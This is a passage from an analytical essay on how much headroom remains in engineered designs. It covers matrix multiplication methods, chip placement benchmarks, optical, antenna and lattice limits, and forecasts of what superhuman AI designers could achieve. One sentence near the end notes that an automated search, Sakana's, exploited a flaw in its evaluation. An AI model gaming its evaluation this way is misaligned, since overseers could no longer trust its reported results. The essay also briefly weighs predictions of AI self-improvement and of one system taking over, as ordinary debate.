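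A method with whole-number weights still works if every weight is replaced by its remainder modulo 2, so the proof covers those methods too. A weight of ½ has no equivalent modulo 2, so a method with fractions might need only 22 multiplications. Tomar puts the minimum for such methods between 19 and 23. Perminov, writing a month later, raises the lower bound to 21 based on a note on GitHub, which needs more checking than a published proof. If that bound is correct, 21 is the only count that would beat Strassen's exponent when the method is used recursively, because a 3×3 method needs 21 or fewer multiplications to do so.

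The lower bound of 34 for 4×4 matrices comes from a general formula by Markus Bläser. The same formula gives 19 for 3×3 matrices, which may be two to four below the true value, so much of the 29% gap probably reflects a weak lower bound rather than room for improvement.

### Adding up all the operations

Researchers had long worked to reduce the number of multiplications but paid much less attention to additions. Laderman's method for 3×3 matrices used 23 multiplications and 98 additions. Later researchers computed the same 23 products with 62 additions, and by July 2026 another method with 23 products needed 55, 44% fewer than Laderman's.

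To see how much this matters, suppose a method for m×m matrices uses r products and q other operations. Multiplying matrices of width n then costs

T(n) = r·T(n/m) + q(n/m)².

For large n, the solution is close to

T(n) ≈ (1 + q/(r − m²)) × n^(log r/log m).

The extra additions affect only the constant factor. For the 3×3 method, cutting the additions from 98 to 55 lowers that constant from 8 to 4.9 and the total work by 38%, while the number of multiplications stays the same.

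The first rational version of the 48-multiplication method used 315 other operations, which gives a leading constant of 10.8 in the total operation count. Winograd's variant of Strassen's method uses 15 for 2×2 matrices, and its constant is 6. With full recursion down to single numbers, the new method would have needed fewer operations only for matrices more than about 10¹⁷ wide. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the 315 to 204 and the constant to 7.375. The two methods now break even at a width of just over a million, where ten levels of recursion save 19% of the multiplications but the extra additions cancel that saving.

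Even this comparison uses a slightly weak baseline. Dumas and colleagues also describe a 4×4 version of Strassen's method with 49 products and 156 other operations. The new method breaks even with that version at a width of about 24 million. Both methods also have versions that use fewer operations by first converting the matrices to another form, with constants of 5.67 for the new method and 5 for Strassen's. If the operations needed for conversion are not counted, those versions break even at a width of about 4,500.

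### Why libraries mostly use the ordinary method

No practical program applies these methods down to single numbers. Modern processors can do a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, so the ordinary method's additions take almost no extra time. Graphics processors and TPUs also have circuits dedicated to ordinary matrix products. Replacing a multiplication with several additions saves time only when the entries are large blocks, so a fast program might use one or two levels of Strassen's method and then switch to the ordinary one.

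The required block size depends on memory traffic. Multiplying two blocks of width b takes about 2b³ operations on 3b² numbers, so the processor uses each number it loads many times. Adding two blocks moves just as many numbers but takes only b² operations, so the processor spends most of that time waiting for data.

Suppose, as a rough example, that a chip can do 100 operations in the time it takes to move one number. Two levels of Strassen's method replace 15 of the 64 block multiplications with 156 block additions. If every addition reads its inputs from memory and writes back its result, the method saves time only once the blocks are about 1,600 wide and the whole matrix about 6,200. Using 48 products instead of 49 removes one more block multiplication but requires 48 more additions and scalings. This saves time only for blocks wider than about 7,200, in matrices about 29,000 wide, and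 then at most 2%. A good program can lower these thresholds by combining several additions in one pass, but the saving would still be small compared with the 23% speedup that AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule gave Gemini's matrix kernel.

Rounding is another problem. Suppose a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 100,000,000. The correct value of c₁₂ is 1, and the ordinary method gets it. Strassen's method first computes m₃ = 1 − 100,000,000, which rounds to −100,000,000 in the common 32-bit format because that format keeps only about seven significant digits. Adding m₅, which is 100,000,000, gives 0. Errors this large require entries of very different sizes, but a general-purpose library has to accept whatever matrices its users supply. More accurate versions of the 48-multiplication method exist, but the lowest constant among those that Dumas and colleagues cite without a conversion is 9.2, instead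 of 7.375.

The multiplication count is an incomplete measure, like the placement score in the AlphaChip dispute, which left out timing. It is still useful, since Medley and colleagues cite methods with fewer multiplications that beat the ordinary method at practical sizes. It is also a good measure when a multiplication takes far longer than an addition, as it does for numbers thousands of digits long. But multiplication of those numbers is commutative, so for a single 4×4 product Waksman's method, which needs 46 multiplications, would beat AlphaEvolve's, which needs 48.

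### The exponent that theorists study

Human researchers have reached much lower exponents than any of these small methods gives. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* describes the search for small methods and the study of the exponent as separate fields. Theorists study how the number of multiplications grows as matrices become infinitely large. They start from a different tensor that is easy to compute, combine a huge number of copies of it, and show that the result contains large matrix products.

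Don Coppersmith and Winograd had reduced the exponent to 2.3755 by 1990. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reached 2.3729 three decades later, and work published in 2024 lowered it to about 2.3716. AlphaEvolve's method improved Strassen's exponent by 0.015, while theorists have improved it by 0.436, all but about 0.004 of that by 1990. The slow progress since then doesn't prove that little headroom remains. Landsberg (2012), in *New lower bounds for the rank of matrix multiplication*, proves that large matrices need at least about 3n² multiplications, which leaves open an exponent as low as 2.

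The algorithms theorists designed to lower the exponent have such large constant factors that they would beat simpler methods only on matrices far too big for any computer. Most matrix multiplication still uses the ordinary method, even though it has the highest exponent.

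## Designs compared with a computed limit

For a few small problems, such as multiplying 2×2 matrices or sorting four numbers, people have proved that the human design was already the best possible. Larger engineering problems rarely allow such a proof, but researchers can still measure how far a design is from the best one by building a test problem around a known answer or by calculating a limit that no design can beat. Unlike a known answer, a calculated limit may be better than any design can achieve.

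### Circuits built around a known layout

Nobody knows the shortest possible wiring for a real chip with a hundred thousand components. In *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*, Chang, Cong and Xie therefore started with a finished layout and built a circuit for which that layout gave the shortest possible wiring. They called the method PEKO, short for "placement example with known optimal wirelength".

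The program first packs components of equal size into a nearly square area. It then adds nets (groups of components that need connecting) one at a time. Each net joins neighbouring components inside the smallest rectangle that can hold them. A net of two components has a half-perimeter wirelength of 1, measured between their centres, and a net of three or four has one of 2. Once all the nets are in place, the program discards the positions, and the placement tool under test receives only the list of connections.

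Components can't overlap, so no layout can make any of these nets shorter. Since every net has its minimum length, the total wirelength is also at its minimum. In the paper's small example, nine components are connected by six nets of two components, two of three and two of four, so the optimal wirelength is 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14.

To make the test more realistic, Chang, Cong and Xie copied the number of components and the mix of net sizes from 18 IBM circuits. The smallest had 12,506 components and the largest 210,341. They also made versions ten times as large, and left 15% of each chip empty. Then they ran three academic placers and a commercial one from Cadence, QPlace:

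| Placer | Wire used, as a multiple of the optimum | Headroom | Multiple on circuits ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPL | 1.46 | 32% | 1.71 |
| QPlace | 1.84 | 46% | 1.88 |
| Dragon | 2.09 | 52% | 2.28 |
| Capo | 2.38 | 58% | 2.54 |

These are averages. The headroom for mPL, for example, is 1 − 1/1.46. No placer finished all 18 of the larger circuits, and Dragon finished only six, so the averages in the last column cover different sets of circuits.

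Even the best placer used almost 50% more wire than necessary. Part of Capo's excess may have been deliberate, because it tends to spread empty space evenly over the chip to make routing easier, which lengthens the wires. But spreading the optimal layout over the empty 15% of the chip would stretch it by about 18% in one direction and add only about 9% to the wirelength, compared with Capo's excess of 138%.

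A more serious objection is that every net in these circuits can be short, whereas some wires in a real chip have to cross most of it. Suppose a placer uses 146 units of wire where 100 would do, an excess of 46%. If the circuit also needed 100 units of long wire, and the placer handled that part perfectly, it would use 246 units instead of 200, an excess of 23%. A placer might also make mistakes with the long wires, so the PEKO ratios could be either too high or too low for real circuits. Chang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and added that their circuits could not test routing or signal delay.

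Later test circuits dealt with some of these objections. For one set, researchers changed the connections of real circuits until an existing layout became optimal, leaving over 60% of the original connections unchanged. Another set included large macros and more empty space. Its reference layouts are provably within 8% of the optimum, and usually within 3%.

The placers improved too, at first slowly. On the smallest PEKO circuit, the next major version of mPL reduced the excess wire from 40% to about 35%. The 2003 ratios don't apply to today's placers, which have had more than two decades of further work. *Advancing Placement*, an overview of the field, predicts more "benchmarking of progress toward optimality", so such benchmarking was evidently not yet routine.

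### Placing several copies of one design

Another test works on real circuits, whose best layout nobody knows. Suppose a placer lays out a circuit with wirelength W₁, then lays out a larger circuit made of k separate copies of it, with wirelength W_k. Putting k copies of the first layout side by side would use kW₁, so the placer should need no more than that. The scaling suboptimality is the excess:

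α(k) = W_k/(kW₁) − 1.

Cheng and colleagues applied this test to Google's public version of the Ariane processor and to versions with two and four copies of it:

| Placer | One copy (mm of wire) | Four copies (mm) | α(2) | α(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 931 | 3,827 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 939 | 3,893 | 0.000 | 0.037 |
| Simulated annealing | 804 | 3,424 | 0.009 | 0.064 |
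| RePlAce | 952 | 3,727 | 0.005 | −0.022 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 745 | 3,049 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

(The paper doesn't give α for Cadence's placer. The values here come from putting its wirelengths into the formula.)

Annealing used 6.4% more wire for four copies of a circuit than four of its own single layouts would have needed, so at least 6% of that wire was unnecessary. This is the worst score in the table, but annealing used less wire than AlphaChip and the human experts at every size. The test compares each method only with itself, so a method that wastes the same share of wire on every circuit gets a perfect score of zero.

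It is more informative to compare every method with the best single layout, which is Cadence's. Four copies of that layout would use 2,981 mm of wire. If they fit side by side on the larger chip, the human layout of that chip has at least 22% headroom in wirelength, and Cadence's layout of it has at least 2.2%. As in the other AlphaChip comparisons, shorter wires don't guarantee better timing.

RePlAce's negative score is a sign of headroom in its single layout, because the average copy in the larger layout used 2.2% less wire. The scores for two copies are too small to interpret, because annealing's wirelength varied by about 0.6% in repeated runs on another version of Ariane, and AlphaChip's varied more without pre-training. The test can still expose a large failure. Without pre-training, AlphaChip used 52% more wire for two copies than for two of its single layouts combined.

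### Turning Maxwell's equations into a limit

Optical designers shape materials on the scale of a wavelength to absorb, focus or redirect light. Because gradient searches find only local optima, Owen Miller, Sean Molesky, Alejandro Rodriguez and others have developed ways to calculate a performance limit from only the material and the region the structure may occupy. Chao, Strekha and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Physical limits on electromagnetic response*.

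Light makes the charges in a structure oscillate, which creates a current, T. For a given structure, Maxwell's equations determine T at every point. The best structure is unknown, so the method uses only equations that hold for every structure and don't contain its shape. One equates the power the current draws from the light with the power the material absorbs plus the power the current radiates. A similar equation for reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between the light and the structure, restricts the timing of the oscillations.

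Let f(T) be the performance to maximize, and write the two conservation equations as g₁(T) = 0 and g₂(T) = 0. For any two numbers λ₁ and λ₂, define

D(λ₁, λ₂) = the maximum over all T of f(T) + λ₁g₁(T) + λ₂g₂(T).

For a real device, both g₁ and g₂ are zero, so the sum equals f(T). D is the largest value the sum can take for any current, whether or not a real device could produce it, so no device can perform better than D. Each choice of λ₁ and λ₂ gives a valid limit, though some limits are infinite and therefore useless, and a computer searches for the choice that makes D as low as possible. Mathematicians call this method Lagrange duality. The maximum is fairly easy to find because f, g₁ and g₂ contain nothing more complicated than squares and products of the current.

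Absorption is a simple example. Light reaches a region through a number of separate channels, which correspond to different wave patterns. Using only the first conservation equation, Chao and colleagues find that a structure can absorb at most this share of the light in one channel:

4ρζ/(1 + ρζ)² if ρζ is below 1, and all of it otherwise.

Here ρ measures how strongly the region radiates into the channel, and it increases with the region's size. The material factor ζ is |χ|²/Im χ, where χ is the material's response to light and Im χ is the part that causes losses. If ρζ is 0.25, the limit is 64%. Halving the losses in a low-loss material roughly doubles ζ, which raises the limit to 89%. The limit on total absorption grows with volume for a very small region and with surface area for a very large one.

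Computer-designed absorbers came very close to this limit when they used metals in a region much smaller than a wavelength or non-conducting materials in a region about a wavelength across. Designs that used non-conducting materials in the smaller region or metals in the larger one fell much further short. Further calculations suggested that much of this shortfall arose because the limit was higher than any design could reach.

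### When an optical limit is too generous

Conserving power over a whole region is a weaker requirement than obeying Maxwell's equations everywhere in it. A current that violates the equations can still conserve power overall if its errors in one place cancel those in another. Researchers can rule out many of these currents by dividing the region into parts and requiring that power be conserved in each.

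According to the limit computed for the whole region, a ball of strongly refracting material could scatter more and more light as the material's losses fell. Computer-designed structures showed no such increase. Enforcing power conservation separately in each of eight shells of the ball removed almost all of the predicted increase. For a light source very close to a structure, the same shell-by-shell method lowered the limit on radiated power by several orders of magnitude, so most of the apparent headroom under the older limit was not real.

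In almost all the examples that Chao and colleagues review, designs from topology optimization come within a factor of ten of the limit. That is useful for problems with millions of adjustable details, but much looser than the results for chip placement. A device at a tenth of its limit might still improve tenfold or already be the best possible.

In one case the limit is exact. When a non-conducting material has to fit inside a ball much smaller than the wavelength, no shape scatters more light than the solid ball, so a designer who starts with the solid ball has no headroom.

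Usually nobody knows whether any structure can reach the limit. The calculation also allows structures that no factory could make, with details of any size and pieces that don't connect. As of 2021, researchers had applied the method only to two-dimensional problems and highly symmetrical three-dimensional ones. Chao and colleagues suggested using the current from the limit calculation as a starting point for designing a device. Two papers from 2025, *Bounds as blueprints* and *Inferring Structure via Duality for Photonic Inverse Design*, address the link between limits and design.

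Every limit also depends on assumptions about the technology. In *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics*, Miller and Monticone (2026) list the assumptions behind each type of limit and the ways around them. For example, some limits can be exceeded with materials that amplify light, and others with materials whose properties change over time. Miller and Monticone expect calculations of these limits to show that some optical devices are already close to them while others could improve by orders of magnitude.

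A limit may also stop applying when a design's size changes. In 1982 Eli Yablonovitch calculated that trapping light in a weakly absorbing film can increase the film's absorption by a factor of at most 4n², where n is the film's refractive index. For silicon, whose n is about 3.5, the limit is about 49. He treated light as rays, which is inaccurate for films thinner than a wavelength, so researchers had to calculate different limits for such films.

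### Stiff lattices and Michell frames

A lattice is a material made of a repeating pattern of bars or plates with empty space between them. In 1963 Zvi Hashin and Shmuel Shtrikman published limits on the stiffness of any mixture of two materials that is equally stiff in all directions. The limits also apply to lattices of this kind, with empty space as the second material. If the solid fills 10% of the volume and has a Poisson's ratio (a measure of how much a material narrows when stretched) of 1/3, roughly that of aluminium, the lattice can have at most 5.3% of the solid's stiffness in tension. A lattice of thin bars has about 1.7%.

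Thin plates do much better than bars because each plate resists stretching in two directions at once. If a lattice stretches by a small fraction e in every direction, a bar stores Ee²/2 of energy per unit of its volume, where E is the solid's stiffness. A plate stores Ee²/(1 − ν), where ν is Poisson's ratio. With ν = 1/3, the plate stores three times as much energy, so a plate lattice resists this kind of stretching three times as strongly as a bar lattice of the same weight. When the plates are thin, this resistance equals the Hashin–Shtrikman limit. A lattice with plates facing in a suitable mix of directions can also approach the limits for other kinds of loading, so these limits are attainable, at least in theory.

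In 1904 A. G. M. Michell worked out the conditions for the lightest possible frame of bars under a given load, and researchers have long tested topology optimization programs against his frames. Sigmund, Aage and Andreassen argued in 2016 that these frames are not always optimal, because a continuous sheet can be stiffer than crossed bars of the same weight where material has to resist loads in two directions. Aage, Andreassen and colleagues (2017) cite that work in *Giga-Voxel Structural Optimization* as an example of a known insight that high-resolution topology optimization can recover. A Michell frame can therefore have headroom when sheets are allowed, even if no arrangement of bars would improve on it.

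The specification matters just as much for lattices. If the load always comes from one direction, a designer can align all the solid with it. The material then has 10% of the solid's stiffness in that direction, nearly twice the 5.3% limit for a lattice that is equally stiff in all directions. A lattice at its stiffness limit may also be a poor choice because thin plates can buckle and closed cells can trap unused powder during metal printing.

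### Small antennas

An antenna much smaller than the wavelength stores a lot of energy for the power it radiates, which restricts it to a narrow band of frequencies. Engineers measure this with the quality factor, Q. The bandwidth, as a fraction of the central frequency, is roughly 1/Q. Chao and colleagues give the Chu limit for an antenna that fits inside a sphere of radius R:

Q ≥ 1/(kR) + 1/(kR)³,

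where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. An antenna with a radius of 8% of a wavelength has kR = 0.5, so its Q is at least 10 and its bandwidth is at most about 10%. Halving the radius raises the minimum Q to 68 and reduces the bandwidth to about 1.5%. A designer who has to halve an antenna's size therefore loses most of its possible bandwidth, however good the design.

A simple wire antenna can't reach this limit, because the Chu formula counts only the energy stored outside the sphere. Currents on the sphere's surface also create a field inside it. In an electric dipole, the simplest small antenna, the inner field stores half as much energy as the outer one, so the lowest possible Q is 1.5 times the Chu value. Hand-designed spherical helices come close to this higher figure, so they have almost no headroom in bandwidth for their size and type, even though their Q is about 50% above the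 Chu limit. In a small coil, the inner field stores twice as much energy as the outer one, so the lowest possible Q is three times the Chu value. A magnetic core reduces the inner energy, so changing the material can give a coil some headroom.

The Chu limit is almost no use for estimating the headroom in the ST5 antenna, because the hard part of the design was the radiation pattern, which the limit doesn't cover. The mission's two frequencies were about 16% apart, which calls for a Q of roughly 6. By the formula, an antenna with a radius of 4 mm could in principle achieve that, and ST5 allowed a cylinder 15 cm across.

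### Gains and remaining distances

The table below lists each measured gain and the remaining distance to the computed limit. The distances are in different units, so they can't be ranked.

| Design | Measured gain | Remaining distance | Can a design reach the limit? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPL's layouts of PEKO circuits | 21% less wire than QPlace's | 32% of the wire | Yes, by construction | Chang and colleagues |
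| Cadence's layout of four Ariane copies | 20% less wire than the human experts' | At least 2.2% of the wire | Best layout unknown | Cheng and colleagues |
| Most optical devices from topology optimization | No human baseline | Up to about a factor of 10 | Usually unknown | Chao and colleagues |
| Tiny solid ball that scatters light | None possible | None | Yes | Chao and colleagues |
| Lattice of thin plates | Three times as stiff as one of thin bars | None in theory | Yes | Hashin–Shtrikman limits |
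| Small spherical wire antenna | No comparison | Q about 1.5 times the limit | Not with an electric dipole of wires on the surface | Chu limit |

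## Whether these results predict what superhuman designers could find

No designer, however capable, can beat a calculated limit on a design. Most engineered products have no useful limit of this kind, so people have to estimate the remaining headroom from what searches have found, and the same results can support opposite estimates.

One argument concludes that little headroom remains:

1. Skilled people have already put enormous effort into mature designs.
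2. Strong optimizers have since improved the complete systems only slightly.
3. Those optimizers are a good stand-in for a superhuman designer.
4. A superhuman designer would therefore find little.

The other concludes that a lot remains:

1. Weak, narrow searches have already beaten experts, sometimes severalfold.
2. A superhuman designer would search better and more widely.
3. Large improvements therefore remain.

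The gain from a search is only a lower bound on headroom, so the search results alone don't establish either conclusion. The first argument holds only if the optimizer came close to the best possible design, and the second only if there is headroom beyond the gain already found.

### Who expects small returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents an argument that returns on search effort are small, though Yudkowsky himself argues the opposite. According to this argument, most search spaces are exponentially vast and searchers soon exhaust the easy finds, so an effort of w returns only about log w. With natural logarithms, a million units of effort return 13.8 units. Adding those 13.8 units to the original effort raises the next return by only about 0.00001 units, so reinvestment soon adds almost nothing.

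Yudkowsky is asking whether an AI can keep improving itself or will slow down, as some design searches do. In the wing study by Lyu and colleagues, for example, adding control points soon stopped reducing drag by much. But that slowdown occurred within one fixed problem, and a designer who runs out of improvements there can move to a different one.

The forum post *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* similarly predicts, as a default intuition, that the returns on extra thinking will fall off steeply for minds slightly above the human level. Willems (2025), in *Beyond the Plateau*, thinks economic limits arrive before physical ones, because in many fields each new generation of technology "costs more and delivers less". But he also points out that nobody knows whether the best superconductor found so far is the best that nature allows. If he is right, the headroom for superconductors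 is also unknown.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, comes closest to describing a ceiling on performance. It argues that human performance in many areas is "essentially near that limit", including forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply, predicts that evidence will overturn both claims. Whichever is right, the result won't transfer to engineering, because randomness limits forecasting, while aerodynamics, materials and loads limit wing design.

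### Why small gains can mislead

Mature baselines are rare among the published cases. People had already spent decades working on airliner wings, sorting networks and the multiplication count. The ST5 helix and the human layouts of BlackParrot were one-off jobs, so they can't support the first argument.

The engineers could often say how mature a design is. GE's designers, for example, already knew their bracket could be lighter. Narayanan argues in a set of slides that experts in a field know much more than AI researchers about what AI can do for their work. A record of how long people worked on a design, and which improvements they knowingly passed over, would make any later gain much easier to interpret.

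Small gains in a whole system are weaker evidence of low headroom than they seem, because the optimizer may have been allowed to change only one part. If a machine has twenty parts of equal weight, and each could be made 20% lighter, a perfect search limited to one part makes the machine 1% lighter. A designer free to change every part could make it 20% lighter, so treating the 1% as the machine's headroom would understate it by a factor of twenty. In practice the error is probably smaller, since people tend to use optimizers on the parts where they expect the largest savings.

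Some improvements come from reorganizing a whole system rather than from improving any of its parts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David on the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics, and factory owners who installed it saw no substantial gain in efficiency. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organizing workers. A search for the best motor to put in an old factory would have correctly found only a small gain for the factory as a whole, but that result would have been a very poor guide to what electricity could do.

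### What people fixed in advance

In every case so far, people chose the objective, the simulator and the features the program could change. Those choices mostly determine how well an optimizer stands in for a better designer.

On a fixed problem, an automated optimizer can be a perfect stand-in for a superhuman designer. An exhaustive search has shown that three items can't be sorted in 16 instructions with the moves and comparisons that AlphaDev used, so no designer of any ability could do it. The optimizer in the wing study came fairly close to being a perfect stand-in, since it reached almost the same drag from three different starting shapes. A superhuman designer who accepted the same outline, constraints and model of the air could probably reduce the drag very little further.

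But such a designer might not accept them. A vectorized quicksort saved far more time than AlphaDev's small routines did, and the GE bracket lost most of its weight once the judges stopped requiring the original stiffness. These results suggest that a wider choice of designs can help more than a better search. People designed the vectorized quicksort and wrote GE's rules, so the results don't show that people had overlooked the wider choice.

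The optimizers are also improving, as they did in Anthropic's test on training code, so old results are a poor guide to what later optimizers will find.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing a machine designer with an unaided human. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. If they are right, the baseline should be the best design that engineers can produce with their optimizers, and each new optimizer improves that baseline. The ST5 antenna is a good example of such joint work, since people chose the wire form and the program found the bends.

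Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to the program's speed, which they think is irrelevant to most other work. But placing chip components and tuning kernels are similar to chess in that a program can score thousands or millions of attempts, far more than any person has time for. By their reasoning, a program could far outperform people at these tasks, provided the score is a good one.

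AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers them on different grounds. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make "it can't possibly do this" calculations irrelevant. That may be true of calculations based on what current systems can do, but it can't be true of a proven limit, such as the minimum of seven multiplications needed to multiply two 2×2 matrices. The two sides disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and resolving that wouldn't show how much lighter a wing can get.

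### What the large gains support

Kokotajlo (2021) makes the clearest use of an engineering result to argue for large returns, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the title refers to a trillionfold increase in computing power. Kokotajlo asks what people could have built with that much computing power and the AI methods of 2020. One of his five imagined projects, "Skunkworks", is modelled on the ST5 antennas, which he describes as "massively more efficient and high-performing" than the contractor's.

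The antennas are a weak basis for the project because nobody knows what their efficiency figures measured, but Kokotajlo's idea doesn't depend on the exact size of that gain. He imagines engineering simulations that use a million times as much computing, and a search that tries 1,000 variations of each design for 1,000 generations.

A search of a million candidates is not unusual. For the TDRS-C satellite, the Ames team may have simulated 25 million antennas. Longer searches bring diminishing returns. If the quality of random designs follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Evolutionary search usually does better than random sampling because it derives new designs from the best earlier ones, but it can still get stuck at a local optimum.

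The better simulations might matter more. Halving the grid spacing in a three-dimensional flow simulation produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work increases 16-fold. A million times the computing would allow a grid about 32 times finer. Engineers could then consider designs they now avoid because they can't predict how those designs will behave. They would also discover problems that coarser models miss, and some reported gains would shrink.

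Kokotajlo himself is "not sure" the project would be a big deal. He gives a 90% chance that the extra computing would have led to AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, but he bases that estimate on all five projects and others he hasn't thought of.

A large gain is also a curious reason to expect another one. If a design had headroom H and a search has achieved a gain G, the headroom left in the improved design is

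(H − G)/(1 − G).

If H is 20% and G is 15%, the remaining headroom is just under 6%. For the three-item sorting routine, G equals H, so no headroom remains. The 84% weight reduction in GE's bracket is evidence that other brackets nobody had tried to lighten may be just as overweight, but not that the winning bracket could lose another 84%.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the headroom in computing from physical limits instead of past gains. It assumes that current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times as many as now. Current chip technology could provide only about a 200-fold gain, according to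 an estimate that Forethought adopts. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed Landauer's limit.

The estimate for software is much less certain. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations and that training GPT-6, then still in the future, would take 10²⁹. If an operation is equally useful in both, people learn 10⁵ times as efficiently as GPT-6 would. Forethought multiplies this by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, on the grounds that AI could learn from better material than people get and use better algorithms than brains do, giving a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹².

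If the assumptions about operations are right, the brain is evidence of headroom in AI training because it is a working, more efficient learner. The additional factor is a judgement, and Forethought presents the whole piece as a rough research note. AI training is also a young technology, so it could have trillionfold headroom while airliner wings have a few percent.

### Physics, testing and manufacture

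A wider search doesn't help where physics sets the limit. No shape of wire gives a small antenna more bandwidth than the Chu limit allows, so a designer who needs more bandwidth has to change another requirement, such as the antenna's size.

Testing limits how quickly improvements arrive. Amdahl's law applies to the length of a project as well as to a program's running time. Suppose a new engine takes two years to design and four to build, test and certify. A designer who worked instantly would shorten the project from six years to four.

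Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by trying, collecting data and trying again, but they took more than two decades because safety limited how fast each round could expand. Better simulation can replace some physical tests, but someone still has to check that the simulation is right.

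They also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate when its developer validated it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not be available in time to be useful. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases. A search can exploit a flaw like this one, as Sakana's did, though the sepsis tool itself didn't come from design optimization. Testing in real conditions may be the only way to expose such a flaw.

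Some designs can't be manufactured, as was the case with the billion-cell wing. This obstacle may be temporary, since factory design also has headroom. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will begin by directing human workers, which could make ordinary manual workers nearly as productive as today's best, or even more productive. Once workers approach the limits of human efficiency, further demand encourages firms to develop robots. A superhuman designer might therefore improve manufacturing first and return to the wing later.

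### Which cases people publish

Published gains probably overstate what a search achieves on a typical problem. Davis found that Google DeepMind had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and improved the best known solution to 13, about a fifth. As of June 2025, the company had published the statements of only those 13 problems. If every published improvement were 10% and the other attempts gained nothing, the average over all attempts would be about 2%.

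People can also choose problems where an improvement is likely. A well-known example is AlphaEvolve's result on how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions it arranged 593, one more than the previous best, which is a gain of 0.17%. Mathematicians have proved that the number can't exceed 868, so the most anyone could have improved on the previous best was 47%. Davis asked whether the team had also tried other dimensions or only this one, where the gap between the best arrangement and the proven limit is especially large.

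A failed search doesn't prove that no headroom exists. Some of the solutions AlphaEvolve didn't improve may already be the best possible, and it may have missed better versions of others. Publishing the failures alongside the proven limits would help separate the two cases.

Another kind of selection could hide headroom. Davis quotes the researcher Simon Frieder, who expects people to apply AlphaEvolve only to the "narrow slice" of tasks they can set up as problems for code to solve. Engineers can also improve designs for these tasks most easily by hand, because they can see at once whether a change helped. More headroom may remain in designs that nobody can score quickly, such as the layout of a hospital or a large program that must be easy to maintain.

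Nobody has measured that headroom, so this is only a guess. Like everyone else, a superhuman designer would have to rely on judgement or wait years for results. The two kinds of selection can't simply cancel out, because one exaggerates the average gain on problems that suit a search, and the other leaves out problems that don't.

### When small gains multiply

Several small gains can add up to a large one, but only if they affect quantities that multiply. The range of a jet airliner is a good example. At a steady speed and a constant ratio of lift to drag,

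R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₀/W₁).

V is the speed, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and c is the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour per unit of thrust. W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise.

A 5% increase in L/D multiplies an aircraft's range by 1.05, and engines that burn 5% less fuel multiply it by 1/0.95, or 1.053. With both improvements, the aircraft flies 10.5% further. If it previously started the cruise at 100 tonnes and burned 30 tonnes of fuel, it now needs about 26.7 tonnes of fuel for the same trip, a saving of 11%.

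Weight is inside the equation's logarithm, so range doesn't change in proportion to it. Cutting 0.4 tonnes from this aircraft's structure while keeping the 30 tonnes of fuel adds about 0.5% to the range. At the most optimistic figure, the billion-cell wing would add roughly as much.

Savings on the parts of a single total add rather than multiply. If every component of an aircraft became 5% lighter, the aircraft would be 5% lighter, however many components it had. A lighter aircraft can also have a smaller wing and smaller engines, which saves a little more weight. The range equation has only four factors to improve, and improving one can make another worse. A longer, thinner wing usually reduces drag but weighs more, and a larger engine fan reduces fuel use but adds weight and drag.

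Successive gains in the same quantity also multiply, until they use up the headroom. If a part's weight can be cut by at most 20%, four rounds of 5% savings remove 18.5%, and a fifth full round would exceed that limit. Forethought's totals are so large because it multiplies factors that each have a lot of headroom, such as 10¹² from software and 10⁶ from chip technology, which together make 10¹⁸.

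Even a single small gain can be valuable at a large enough scale. An airline that spends $1 billion a year on fuel saves $10 million by burning 1% less. A small gain can also let a product do something it couldn't do before. An airliner with a range of 9,500 km can't fly a 10,000 km route without stopping, but with 10.5% more range it can (ignoring the fuel it must hold in reserve).

### Better products and decisive advantages

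An airliner that flies 10.5% further might win most of the orders for long routes. But it wouldn't give its maker a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can't catch up or resist. Competitors can study a product once it is on sale, and sometimes the improvement is public from the start, as AlphaDev's sorting routines were.

An article in the newsletter Understanding AI predicts that advanced AI will lead to a "pluralistic and competitive economy" rather than a single system that takes over the world. Small headroom in mature designs would support that prediction only weakly. It would mean that a better designer could not get far ahead by refining products that everyone already makes, but a decisive advantage is more likely to come from a new technology than from a better version of an old one.

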